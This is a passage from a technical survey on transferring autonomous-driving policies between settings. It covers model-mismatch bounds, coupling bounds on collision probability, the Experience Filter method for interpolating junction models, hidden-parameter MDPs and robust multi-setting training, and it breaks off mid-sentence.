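Demirci and colleagues need three more quantities to extend the analysis from one step to a whole drive. $D$ is the largest distance between two states, and $K_1$ is the largest change in cost per unit of distance. The third, $K_2$, applies when two cars in the same setting take the same action. If their beliefs are a distance $w$ apart, the distributions of their next beliefs are at most $K_2w$ apart. The results require $\gamma K_2<1$.

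Let $L=K_1/(1-\gamma K_2)$ and $\Delta=3D(d_T+d_Z)$. With a corrected filter and the right initial belief, a policy that is optimal for the source costs more than the best policy for the target by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps the mismatch affects directly, and the other from the later steps that each effect can influence. If the source setting also satisfies the conditions, with its own constant $\hat L$, the bound falls to $\gamma(L+\hat L)\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

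With the old filter, the beliefs themselves are also wrong. Each update shrinks or stretches the existing error and then adds a new one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(b_{t+1},\hat b_{t+1})\big]\le K_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(b_t,\hat b_t)\big]+\epsilon,$$

where $b_t$ is the correct belief, $\hat b_t$ is the old filter's, and $\epsilon\le 2Dd_T+3Dd_Z$ is the error from one wrong update. If $K_2$ is below 1, the average error over a long run is at most $\epsilon/(1-K_2)$. The old filter's belief never becomes correct, but it does not drift further and further away either. The limit on the loss becomes

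$$2L\left[\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K_2)}\right]\Delta+\frac{2LD\,(3-2\delta(Z))}{1-\gamma K_2}\,d_0,$$

where $d_0$ is the total variation distance between the two initial beliefs and $\delta(Z)$ is the overlap coefficient for the readings. If the penalties differ as well, by at most $e$ in any step, a further $2e/(1-\gamma)^2$ comes on top.

Some numbers show the size of these limits. Let the cost of a step lie between 0 and 1, with $D=K_1=1$, $K_2=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.95$. No policy can then cost more than 20 in total. For a mismatch of $d_T+d_Z=0.001$ and a correct initial belief, the limits are:

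| Which setting satisfies the conditions | Corrected filter | Old filter |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Target and source | 0.22 | 0.65 |

Under the weaker conditions, a mismatch of one part in a thousand could lower performance by more than a fifth of its possible range. Using the old filter raises the limit by 10 per cent in the first row and triples it in the second. These ratios compare worst-case limits, so they do not predict how much an actual car would gain from a corrected filter.

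The condition $\gamma K_2<1$ is a serious obstacle for driving. In one of the paper's examples, a position moves along a line with normally distributed noise, cut off at the ends. $K_2$ is guaranteed to be below 1 for every sensor only if the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about 1.2 times the length of the line. Traffic is far more predictable than that over a tenth of a second. The paper offers an alternative for motion that brings different states closer together, but two cars at the same steady speed stay the same distance apart.

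In a model with a terminal crash state, such as Brechtel's, a crashed car stays crashed and an intact car will almost certainly still be intact one step later, so the dynamics do not bring the two states together. If the sensors can tell them apart, $K_2$ is close to 3 or larger under the first route, and the cost limits do not apply unless the model restarts the trip after a crash.

### Models that converge without becoming safe

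Engineers often expect to close the remaining gap by improving the source model with more data. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, ask whether the policy's cost must then approach the optimum. The answer depends on what "approach" means for the models. They consider three kinds of convergence:

- Weak convergence requires the average of every bounded continuous function of the next state to converge. Small displacements that shrink to nothing satisfy it.
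- Setwise convergence requires the probability of each fixed event to converge.
- Convergence in total variation requires the probabilities of all events to converge together, at the same rate.

Weak convergence of the assumed model to the true one is not enough to make the predicted cost accurate. In one counterexample, the true state jumps between 1 and −1 forever. In the assumed model, it first jumps to a point just short of 1 or −1, then goes to 0 and stays there. The sensor gives no information, and the cost is the squared error of the car's guess. As the assumed model improves, the first jump lands closer to 1 or −1. At a discount of 0.95, the cost under the assumed model approaches 0.95, but the actual cost is 19. The policy is fine, because 0 is the best guess after the first step in both models, but the predicted cost is too low by a factor of 20. That error still invalidates a safety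 guarantee, because the guarantee is a prediction of the cost.

The policy can fail too. Kara and Yüksel describe a system in which the true state always moves to exactly 1, while the assumed model always moves to a point slightly to one side of 1. A policy that is optimal from a given starting point in the assumed model can choose any action at 1, because that model never reaches 1. If it chooses the highest-cost action there, it incurs a cost of 3 at every later step in the true system, where the best policy incurs none. This happens even though the example has no hidden information. Under some continuity conditions, the policy is robust if it is optimal from every starting state, including those the assumed model never visits. A network trained only on the situations its simulator produces does not have this property.

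A similar construction shows that setwise convergence does not guarantee near-optimal performance. The assumed model confines the state to alternate thin strips of an interval, but the true state can fall anywhere in the interval. The cost of the policy designed for the assumed model approaches 2.5 times the optimum.

Even convergence in total variation is not enough if the models converge only separately for each action. In one example, the model's error disappears for every fixed action, but each version of the model still has a large error for some action. Optimisation picks that action because the error makes its predicted cost low. The predicted cost is 1.1 per step, while the true cost is about 1.42. Planners that search many possible futures are exposed to the same effect, because a search for the best action favours actions whose costs the model underestimates.

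Uniform convergence in total variation avoids all of these problems. Kara and Yüksel prove that if only the transition model is wrong, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d_T,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost in one step. For $\gamma=0.95$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $d_T=0.001$ this comes to 1.5. The result requires only a bounded cost, so the obstacles connected with $K_2$ disappear. It also covers the old filter directly, because the proof treats the policy as a fixed rule from past readings and actions to the next action. The price is that total variation treats every displacement, however small, as a complete mismatch if the model has no noise.

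### A bound on collision probability

The same view of the policy leads to a bound on collisions. Moving the car to another city changes the histories it encounters, but if it keeps its old filter, it still takes the same action after a given history. This also holds for finite-state controllers and networks with memory.

Imagine two copies of the car, one in the source setting and one in the target, with the same states, actions and possible readings. Two distributions at total variation distance $d$ can always be sampled together so that the outcomes differ with probability exactly $d$. Drawing the random events for both cars in this way, which probabilists call a coupling, keeps the two drives identical for as long as possible:

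1. The initial states differ with probability at most $d_0$.
2. As long as the two drives have been identical, the cars have the same history and therefore take the same action.
3. Given the same state and action, the next states differ with probability at most $d_T$.
4. Given the same next state, the readings differ with probability at most $d_Z$.

The drives therefore remain identical for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-d_0)[(1-d_T)(1-d_Z)]^H$. If they are identical, either both cars collide or neither does. The target's collision probability can thus exceed the source's only by the probability that the drives have separated:

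$$P_{\text{target}}\le P_{\text{source}}+1-(1-d_0)\big[(1-d_T)(1-d_Z)\big]^H\le P_{\text{source}}+d_0+H\,(d_T+d_Z).$$

Kara and Yüksel prove the transition part of this inequality to obtain their cost bound. The terms for the readings and the initial state follow from the same argument.

Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second is 100 steps, and an hour is 36,000. With no initial mismatch, the bound allows the following increases in collision probability:

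| Total mismatch per step, $d_T+d_Z$ | Over 10 seconds | Over one hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.1 | no limit |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.00036 |

To certify that collision risk increases by at most one in a million over ten seconds, engineers would need a per-step mismatch of about $10^{-8}$. For the same limit over an hour, they would need about $3\times10^{-11}$.

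A better proof could not relax these requirements much. Suppose the two settings are identical except that in the target, at every step, a person runs out from behind a parked van with probability 0.001, too close for any car to stop. Suppose also that the policy never collides in the source. The mismatch is $d_T=0.001$. Over 100 steps, the collision probability in the target is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5 per cent, and the bound is 10 per cent. Any valid bound that uses only these distances must therefore be at least 9.5 per cent for this mismatch and number of steps.

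For most mismatches, though, the bound is very pessimistic, because total variation counts every difference between the settings, whether or not it affects safety. If a sensor's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a calibration shift of size $C$ gives $d_Z\le 0.4\,C/\sigma$, by a formula from Demirci and colleagues. For a shift of 10 centimetres in a sensor with a typical error of 50 centimetres, this limit is 0.08. After 13 readings, or 1.3 seconds, the sum exceeds 1 and the bound no longer excludes anything, although a shift that small might not cause a single collision in practice.

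Engineers can tighten the bound by counting mismatches only where the policy goes. At each step, the probability that the drives separate depends on the mismatch at the current state and action, so the bound can be the sum of the average mismatches at each step along drives in the source. If the two settings differ by 0.001 only during the 2 of 100 steps when the car is passing a blocked view, the added risk is at most 0.002 instead of 0.1. Engineers can simulate drives in the source to estimate how often the policy visits such places.

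The coupling argument also carries over two of the guarantees from the source. A limit of $\epsilon$ on the collision probability over a fixed window becomes $\epsilon+d_0+H(d_T+d_Z)$ for a window at the start of the drive. For a later window the mismatch from all the earlier steps counts as well, because the car may arrive there in a different situation and with a different history. For an expected-cost limit that charges 1 for a collision and then ends the trip, the budget $d$ becomes

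$$d+d_0+\frac{\gamma\,(d_T+d_Z)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, a mismatch of 0.001 per step adds 0.019 to the collision budget, which is 190 times the original budget if that was one collision in ten thousand trips.

Correcting the filter for the target setting should improve the car's decisions there, but it also changes which action follows a given history, so the collision probability measured in the source setting with the old filter no longer applies. To use the bound, the engineers would have to run the policy with the corrected filter in the source setting, where that filter is wrong, and measure the collision probability again. The bound would then apply, although it would start from that new probability, which may be higher than the old one.

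### Measuring the mismatch

Data from the target setting can prove a large mismatch much more easily than they can rule one out. The difference in any event's probability between the two settings is a lower bound on the total variation distance. If drivers cut in on 3 per cent of occasions in the source and 8 per cent in the target, under the same conditions, the distance is at least 0.05. A classifier can search for such events automatically. It receives recorded next steps that follow the same scenes and actions, half from each setting, and predicts which setting each came from. The best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, so a classifier that is right 55 per cent of the time on fresh data shows that the average distance is at least 0.10. Accuracy no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might still tell the settings apart.

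Upper limits are much harder to obtain. To show with 95 per cent confidence that one specific event missing from the source model has a probability below $10^{-8}$ per step, engineers need about 300 million independent steps without seeing it. That is 8,300 hours of driving at ten steps a second, and successive steps are not independent. Comparing the frequency of an event that occurs in both settings takes far more data. If the event happens about half the time, the sampling error falls to $10^{-8}$ only after some $2.5\times10^{15}$ steps, or roughly eight million years of driving for one car. The distance also covers every event in every state, including states the car has never visited. The recordings contain sensor readings rather than true states, so a change in traffic can look like a change in the sensors.

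Kara and Yüksel point out a further difficulty with learned models, which is that a distribution built directly from recorded samples generally converges to the true one only weakly. For example, a distribution built from recorded positions stays at total variation distance 1 from any smooth distribution, however many positions are recorded. The estimates do converge in total variation if the model has finitely many states and actions and the training visits every combination again and again. They also do so if the random part of the motion has a smooth density, the rest of the motion is known and the engineers use a suitable density estimator. These results guarantee convergence but don't give the error after a particular number of kilometres.

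The remaining option is to calculate the mismatch from engineering knowledge, using formulas from Demirci and colleagues. If a motion model predicts the next position with an error of at most $C$, and the assumed distribution of the random part is off by a Wasserstein distance $w$, the transition models differ by at most $C+w$ in Wasserstein distance. The formula for calibration shifts gives $d_Z$ from sensor specifications. By that formula, a mismatch of $10^{-8}$ would require calibration accurate to within about 13 nanometres when the typical error is 50 centimetres.

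A Wasserstein distance is easier to estimate, but by itself it does not bound the collision probability. If another car passes 5 centimetres clear in the source and the target shifts its path by 10 centimetres, the collision probability can go from 0 to 1. A safety margin solves this for a single step. If the car keeps a margin $m$ in the source beyond the distance needed to avoid a collision, a collision in the target requires a displacement larger than $m$, which has probability at most $w_T/m$. With an average displacement of 1 centimetre and a margin of 1 metre, this bound is 1 per cent. Over many steps the displacements can add up, and the car's reactions can enlarge them, so the single-step bounds cannot simply be added.

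### Average cost and rare crashes

Bounds on lost performance compare the transferred policy with the best policy for the target setting. If every policy crashes often in that setting, for instance because the fog is too thick for the sensors, the transferred policy can have no loss and still be dangerous.

Shorter delays can also offset extra crashes in the expected cost. If a crash adds 10,000 units and the transferred policy saves one unit of delay per trip compared with the best policy, it can have one extra crash in 10,000 trips with no loss in expected cost. A separate collision budget prevents this exchange, but the bounds of Demirci and colleagues apply to a policy that is optimal for the single cost being bounded. The proof by Kara and Yüksel covers any policy and any bounded cost, so it also works for a separate safety cost. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the discount factor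 is 0.95, a transition mismatch of 0.001 can raise the discounted total by up to 0.76.

Discounting gives late crashes little weight. At ten decisions a second, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a crash after ten seconds only 0.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, so the probability of a crash within those ten seconds can be up to 169 times the expected discounted cost of crashes. To certify a crash probability of at most one in a million over that period, the expected discounted cost would have to be below $6\times10^{-9}$. A discount factor closer to 1 gives later crashes more weight but makes the bounds on lost performance much looser. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ by 26.

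Long-run average criteria do not discount, but they are more sensitive to small persistent errors. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel, 2020) compares a state that stays at 0 with one that drifts by $1/n$ at every step, where the cost is the distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1. For a drift of one millimetre per step and a discount of 0.95, the discounted cost is 0.38 out of a possible 20. The average cost is 1, the worst possible value, however small the drift, because the state is eventually more than a metre away and never comes back.

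Kara and colleagues restore robustness by adding conditions on the system's long-run behaviour, such as uniform ergodicity, which means that the influence of the starting state fades at a rate that holds for all starting states. Such a system also recovers from every bad state. That may be a reasonable assumption about a car's position in its lane, but not about collisions, because a car does not recover from a collision as it does from drifting in its lane.

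## Combining policies from known junctions for a new one

Engineers who have policies for several junctions can try to combine them into a policy for a new junction, instead of transferring a single one. *Experience Filter* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2023) does this for T-junctions. The method needs no driving data from the new junction, so the transfer is zero-shot. The Experience Filter is a weighted average of transition models, not a filter in the sense of a belief update.

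### From recorded drives to a new policy

The POMDP covers the car and one other vehicle. Each state combines the car's position (before, at, inside or after the junction), whether it has a clear view, the other vehicle's position, whether that vehicle blocks the car's path, and whether its driver is cautious, normal or aggressive. This gives $4\times2\times4\times2\times3=192$ states. The car can stop, edge forward or go. If several vehicles are nearby, the planner runs one POMDP for each and takes the safest resulting action. This assumes that the other drivers act mostly independently.

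The method then works in five steps:

1. The car drives through a known junction many times. The true states are hidden, so at each step the method takes the most probable state under the current belief and counts the transitions between those states.
2. It stores the counts as Dirichlet distributions, one for each state and action. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. It has one positive number per outcome, which works like a count. If three outcomes start at 1 each and the car then observes them 8, 2 and 0 times, the numbers become 9, 3 and 1, and the average estimates are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.
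3. Three descriptors characterise each junction: corner visibility (two values), traffic density (three) and driver behaviour (three). Together they define 18 types.
4. For a new junction with descriptors $x$, a Gaussian kernel gives each known junction $x_i$ a weight that falls with distance:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\ell^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\ell^2\big)}.$$

5. The new transition model is $\hat T_x=\sum_i w_i T_i$, and the planner solves the resulting POMDP with QMDP.

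Yildiz and colleagues treat the 110,592 transition probabilities as the stored policy. This works because they keep the observation model and the reward fixed, so only $T$ can change the solution. The belief update at the new junction also uses the averaged model, so its filter is an estimate of the corrected one.

The length scale $\ell$ determines how many junctions contribute. Suppose one known junction is at distance 1 from the new one and another is at distance 2. With $\ell=0.5$, the closer junction gets 99.8 per cent of the weight, so the method almost copies that junction's policy. With $\ell=1$ it gets 82 per cent, and with $\ell=5$ only 51 per cent, which is close to a plain average.

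Counting only the most probable state loses information about less likely ones. Suppose a driver is aggressive in 40 of 100 similar moments, and the belief correctly gives 40 per cent to "aggressive" and 60 per cent to "normal" each time. All 100 counts then go to "normal", and the stored model contains no aggressive drivers in that situation.

### Results in simulation and on a real car

Yildiz and colleagues ran 101 scenarios for each junction type in CARLA, a driving simulator, and varied how many types the method could draw on. They compared it with the model of the nearest known junction, a single model trained on the pooled data, and a model trained directly on the test junction. Direct training gave a collision-risk score of 0.435, where lower is better.

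| Known junction types | Experience Filter | Nearest known junction | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.564 | 0.414 | 0.748 |
| 9 | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.811 |
| 12 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.684 |
| 15 | 0.459 | 0.541 | 0.849 |

With 15 known types, the Experience Filter came close to direct training, but the nearest-junction method scored better than the filter with 3, 6 and 9. The error ranges are wide, and at 15 types those of the Experience Filter (±0.147) and the nearest-junction method (±0.155) overlap heavily. The Experience Filter's advantage over pooled data is clearer, because their ranges do not overlap at 15 types. With 6 known types, the nearest-junction method scored better than direct training, which was supposed to mark the best achievable result. That may be noise, or it may be because the planner maximises its reward and not this score.

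The score is the inverse of the smallest distance between the car and any other vehicle during a run, divided by the largest such value in all the tests. It is not a collision probability. An average of 0.459 corresponds to a typical closest distance about 2.2 times the closest approach in any test. Yildiz and colleagues report no collision counts, and a policy could keep the car well away from other vehicles in most runs and still crash in a few.

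The benefit of averaging is easier to see in comfort and speed. With 12 known types, the normalised crossing time was 0.514 (range ±0.013) for the Experience Filter, 0.638 (range ±0.042) for the nearest junction and 0.913 for pooled data. With 15 known types, however, the test is easy, because only three of the 18 types remain and each differs from at least one known type by a single step in one descriptor.

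The trial on a real car tested learning transition models from data, but not the kernel. The team started with a uniform model at a junction where parked cars blocked the view, and the car kept switching between stopping and edging forward. They then drove it five times round a loop of three junctions and used that experience at the original junction. The car now edged forward until it believed that no vehicle was coming, and it crossed faster and more smoothly. The uniform model is a weak baseline, however, and the trial gives little evidence of how often either policy would fail.

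### What similar descriptors leave out

Yildiz and colleagues assume that the observation model is the same everywhere. Their state includes whether the car has a clear view, so the model can represent a blocked corner, but none of the three descriptors covers fog or a different sensor. The kernel would therefore give the foggy junction from the earlier example the same weights as in clear weather. Missed detections can also distort the stored transitions. If a detector misses a vehicle until it is close, the counts may record a path that suddenly became blocked, and the method will model the sensor fault as traffic behavior.

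The method also requires the descriptors in advance. Yildiz and colleagues consider this reasonable because visibility hardly changes and lidar can measure traffic density. Driver behaviour is harder to determine before arrival. They suggest inferring it from the surroundings, for instance by assuming that drivers near a school are cautious, but this means guessing part of the transition model that the method is supposed to supply.

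Finally, the average makes sense only if junctions with similar descriptors have similar traffic. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, state this condition precisely for fully observed problems:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|T_x(s'\mid s,a)-T_y(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le L\,\|x-y\|,$$

with a similar limit for the rewards. Even when the condition holds, the amount of experience needed can grow exponentially with the number of descriptors, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Their own algorithm divides the descriptor space into cells and learns one model per cell. For 100-step episodes, $L=1$ and a permitted loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its guarantee calls for cells with a radius of 0.000125. Three descriptors scaled from 0 to 1 then require about 64 billion cells.

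Some differences between places, such as driving on the left or the right, have no useful halfway point. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy trained on Singapore's left-hand traffic and then used in a simulated Boston scene. One vehicle drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four controlled vehicles had collided and none had reached its goal.

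Road layout can have a similar effect. *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) reports that three baseline policies trained at two-lane junctions almost never managed to cross a single-lane one. The Experience Filter's descriptors do not include the number of lanes. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network trained end to end at a junction failed completely at motorway merging. Methods built on a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the planned path, succeeded in 83.3 to 87.8 per cent of the hardest merging tests.

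The kernel also treats similarity as symmetric, so a quiet junction is as far from a busy one as the busy one is from it. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) found that policies trained on NuPlan clearly got worse on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which averages 85 vehicles per scenario against NuPlan's 52, while transfer in the other direction improved some measures. Those experiments transferred trained policies, not transition models, but they suggest that distance alone is a poor guide to which experience will be useful.

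### Traffic that exists at neither junction

Averaging two perfectly accurate models can produce a wrong one. Suppose the car edges out in front of an approaching vehicle, and they will collide unless the other driver brakes in at least one of the next three seconds. The probability that a driver brakes in any given second is 0.9 at junction A, where drivers are cautious, and 0.1 at junction B, where they are aggressive. A new junction has the descriptor "normal", halfway between the two, so each gets a weight of one half and the averaged probability is 0.5.

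In the averaged model, drivers change between braking and not braking from one second to the next half the time. At both real junctions they do so only 18 per cent of the time. The averaged traffic is therefore more erratic than the traffic at either place, and this affects the predicted risk:

| What the new junction is like | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Averaged model | 12.5% |
| Like A | 0.1% |
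| Like B | 72.9% |
| Like A or B, with equal probability | 36.5% |

The averaged model is right if every driver at the new junction brakes with probability 0.5 in each second. If half of the drivers behave as at A and half as at B, the model underestimates the risk by a factor of about three. The Experience Filter's state includes each driver's aggressiveness, which can capture some of these lasting differences between drivers. The problem remains for any lasting difference that the state omits, such as a bend that makes every driver notice the car late.

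Interpolation comes with no safety guarantee. Proofs or tests at the known junctions concern other policies and other transition models, and the planner computes the new policy from a model that nobody has checked against the new junction. In principle, engineers could calculate the collision probability in the averaged model and add the earlier bound for model error. The mismatch satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(T_x,\hat T_x)\le\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(T_x,T_i),$$

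but the right-hand side contains $T_x$, the unknown model. If they were willing to assume that one step in a descriptor changes the probabilities by at most 0.1, and the known junctions were all one step away, the bound on added collision risk would reach 1 after ten decisions, or one second of driving.

No policy can guarantee avoiding a crash with probability one, because the positive starting counts in the Dirichlet distributions give every transition some probability, including those that lead straight to a crash. Removing the starting counts would give probability zero to any transition the car had not seen at the known junctions, and the new junction might contain such transitions.

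### Working out the new setting while driving

A model that fixes the junction type at the start of each episode avoids the erratic drivers. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) studies this arrangement, in which one of several fully observed models applies for the whole episode and the decision-maker keeps a belief about which one. In the example above, the predicted risk before any observation is then 36.5 per cent. After one second without braking, the probability of being at a B-type junction rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the chance of braking in the next second falls to 18 per cent, whereas the averaged model would still predict 50 per cent.

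*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) extends this idea to continuous differences between tasks. A hidden parameter $\theta$, such as the mass of a bat or the handling of a car, determines the dynamics $T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)$ and stays fixed during the task. The method learns a set of basis functions from earlier tasks and predicts the change in each state variable as a weighted sum of these functions. In a new task, it updates only its belief about the weights.

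They tested this by balancing poles of different masses and lengths on a cart. With 50 observations from the new pole, their model's squared error for the change in the pole's angular velocity was $2.5\times10^{-6}$, compared with $1.5\times10^{-5}$ for a model fitted to the pooled data and the new observations. Averaged across all four state variables, however, the two models' errors were almost equal, at $2.6\times10^{-4}$ and $2.7\times10^{-4}$. Killian, Daulton and colleagues later replaced the original regression model with a Bayesian neural network to handle larger problems (*Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, 2017).

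A hidden-parameter model is itself a POMDP, but an easy one, because everything except $\theta$ is visible. A car at a blocked corner would have to infer both the local driving style and the presence of a hidden vehicle from the same readings, and different combinations of the two can explain the same evidence, as in the earlier example with the prior and the miss rate. Online inference also carries a risk that the Experience Filter avoids, because the car learns that drivers do not brake by being in front of a driver who fails to brake.

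Fu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Model and Policy Transfer in Hidden-Parameter MDPs*, calculate what a wrong estimate of $\theta$ can cost. If the error is at most $e$ and the car plans with the resulting model, the loss in expected discounted reward is at most

$$\left[\frac{r_\theta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,r_s\,t_\theta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma t_s)}\right]e.$$

Here $r_\theta$ and $t_\theta$ limit how fast the reward and the transitions change with the parameter, $r_s$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state, and $t_s$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. With all four equal to 1, $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 can reduce the total discounted reward by 4, out of a possible 20. A crash penalty that applies on contact but not a centimetre away makes $r_s$ very large, so the bound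 is of little use for collisions. Fu and colleagues also analyse policies that take the estimate of $\theta$ directly as an input, and find that these are more robust where different actions have similar effects. Their experiments involved moving a simulated ball towards a goal.

Driving conditions may also change during a trip, which the original model excludes. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) detects such changes as they happen. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the hidden parameter its own transition model so that a partner's strategy can change within an episode.

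Like the Experience Filter, the method in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) predicts with a weighted sum of learned models, but it fits the weights to recent observations instead of calculating them from descriptors. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues also add a shield and prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure rate of the predictions and $\bar\epsilon$ depends on how often the shield finds a safe action. In their simulated robot tests, $\delta$ was 2 per cent. At ten decisions a second, that alone would permit one unsafe step every five seconds on average. The proof assumes that the prediction errors stay within their stated limits, the property most in doubt in a new setting.

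### Comparing predictions instead of hidden states

All these methods need the settings to share a definition of the state. A predictive state representation avoids this by describing the situation through the probabilities of future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and readings, for instance "edge forward, see nothing, edge forward, see a vehicle". A small set of core tests can be enough to predict all the others. If $p$ holds their current probabilities, the update after action $a$ and reading $o$ is

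$$p'=\frac{M_{ao}\,p}{m_{ao}^{\top}p},$$

where $M_{ao}$ and $m_{ao}$ are a matrix and a vector learned for that pair. Two junctions with different hidden causes can then count as similar if they lead to the same predictions.

Sekharan, Natarajan and Rajasekaran (2017), in *Transfer from Multiple Linear Predictive State Representations (PSR)*, used such predictions to choose between old policies. Their first algorithm picked the source setting whose core tests were most probable in the target. It worked badly because probable events are not necessarily the ones that matter for the decision. They then chose a few informative tests by hand. At every step, the revised algorithm searches each source for a history that leads to similar predictions, and takes the action that the best-matching source's policy would take after that history. It succeeded in target mazes with six and eight free cells.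 However, it requires a complete model of the target, and engineers who have such a model can use it to plan directly.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead predict outcomes that have the same meaning in every task and learn reusable skills from those predictions. A transferred policy is optimal under certain conditions, but only where the two tasks share abstract states. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, group whole histories into a few abstract states and bound the loss when a POMDP starts from unfamiliar states. They keep the transition and observation models fixed, so their result would cover a longer approach to the same junction but not a junction with different drivers.

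A car can learn a new task from less data if the task's predictive model is exactly a weighted average of the models of $m$ known tasks. *Provable Benefits of Multi-task RL under Non-Markovian Decision Making Processes* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the data requirement then grows with $mH$ instead of $r^2|O||A|H^2$, apart from logarithmic terms. Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $r$ measures the complexity of the model, and $|O|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible readings and actions. With 15 known tasks, 100 steps per episode, 100 possible readings, three actions and $r=10$, these factors are 1,500 and 300 million. The car still has to collect data in the target setting to find the weights. The theorem limits the loss in reward after learning, but not the number of collisions during it.

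## Training one policy for many possible settings

Engineers who do not know which setting the car will face can assemble many candidate settings and train one policy on all of them. Unlike interpolating between junctions, this approach does not require a description of the new setting, but the candidates must include that setting or a similar one. The engineers also have to decide how to score a policy that does well in some candidates and badly in others.

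### Average, worst case and regret

Suppose the car will face either ordinary traffic, with probability 95 per cent, or aggressive traffic, with probability 5 per cent. An assertive policy fails in 0.1 per cent of crossings in ordinary traffic and in 5 per cent in aggressive traffic. A cautious policy fails in 0.5 and 1 per cent. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the failure probability of policy $\pi$ in setting $i$, and $w_i$ the probability of that setting. Engineers can then pursue one of three aims:

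- The best average minimises $\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$. This is the aim of domain randomization, which draws a new simulated setting for every training episode.
- The best worst case minimises $\max_i J_i(\pi)$.
- The smallest worst-case regret minimises $\max_i\,[J_i(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J_i(\pi')]$. Regret is the gap between the policy and the best available policy for that setting.

The table gives all figures in per cent and measures regret against the better of the two basic policies.

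| Policy | Ordinary | Aggressive | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.1 | 5 | 0.345 | 5 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 1 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Assertive on a random 1 in 11 crossings, otherwise cautious | 0.46 | 1.36 | 0.509 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Identifies the traffic, always correctly | 0.1 | 1 | 0.145 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifies the traffic, wrong 10% of the time | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.203 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

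The assertive basic policy performs better on average than the cautious one, and would continue to do so until the probability of aggressive traffic reached 9.1 per cent, but the cautious policy has the better worst case. If the safety requirement were an expected failure rate of at most 0.4 per cent, the assertive policy would meet it on average, but its failure rate in aggressive traffic would be more than twelve times the limit.

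A random mixture of the two has the smallest regret among the policies that cannot identify the traffic. It fails slightly more often in aggressive traffic in exchange for fewer failures in ordinary traffic. Regret and worst case differ more if one setting is hopeless. If the candidate settings also included fog so thick that every policy failed in 6 per cent of crossings, the worst case would be 6 per cent for every policy and could not be used to choose between them. Regret in the fog would be zero for every policy despite the 6 per cent failure rate, so the choice would still depend on the other two settings.

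The last two rows show what memory can add. A car that watches a few drivers before it crosses can be assertive in ordinary traffic and cautious in aggressive traffic. If its judgement is right 90 per cent of the time, the probability of aggressive traffic is 0.6 per cent when it judges the traffic ordinary and 32 per cent when it judges the traffic aggressive. These probabilities fall on either side of the 9.1 per cent threshold, so following the judgement gives the best average. With a judgement this unreliable, however, always being cautious gives a better worst case, 1 per cent compared with 1.4 per cent for following the judgement.

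### The setting as a hidden state

A car that infers how local traffic behaves from observing a few drivers treats the setting as a hidden part of the state, like the parameter $\theta$ in the hidden-parameter models.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that this kind of partial observability arises even if the sensors capture the scene completely. After training on limited data $D$, several models $M$ of the unseen settings remain possible, with probabilities $P(M\mid D)$. They define the epistemic POMDP as the problem in which each episode draws one of these models, keeps it until the end and shows the decision-maker only the state $s$. If the real setting comes from the assumed prior, the expected performance of a policy in the new setting is exactly its performance in this POMDP:

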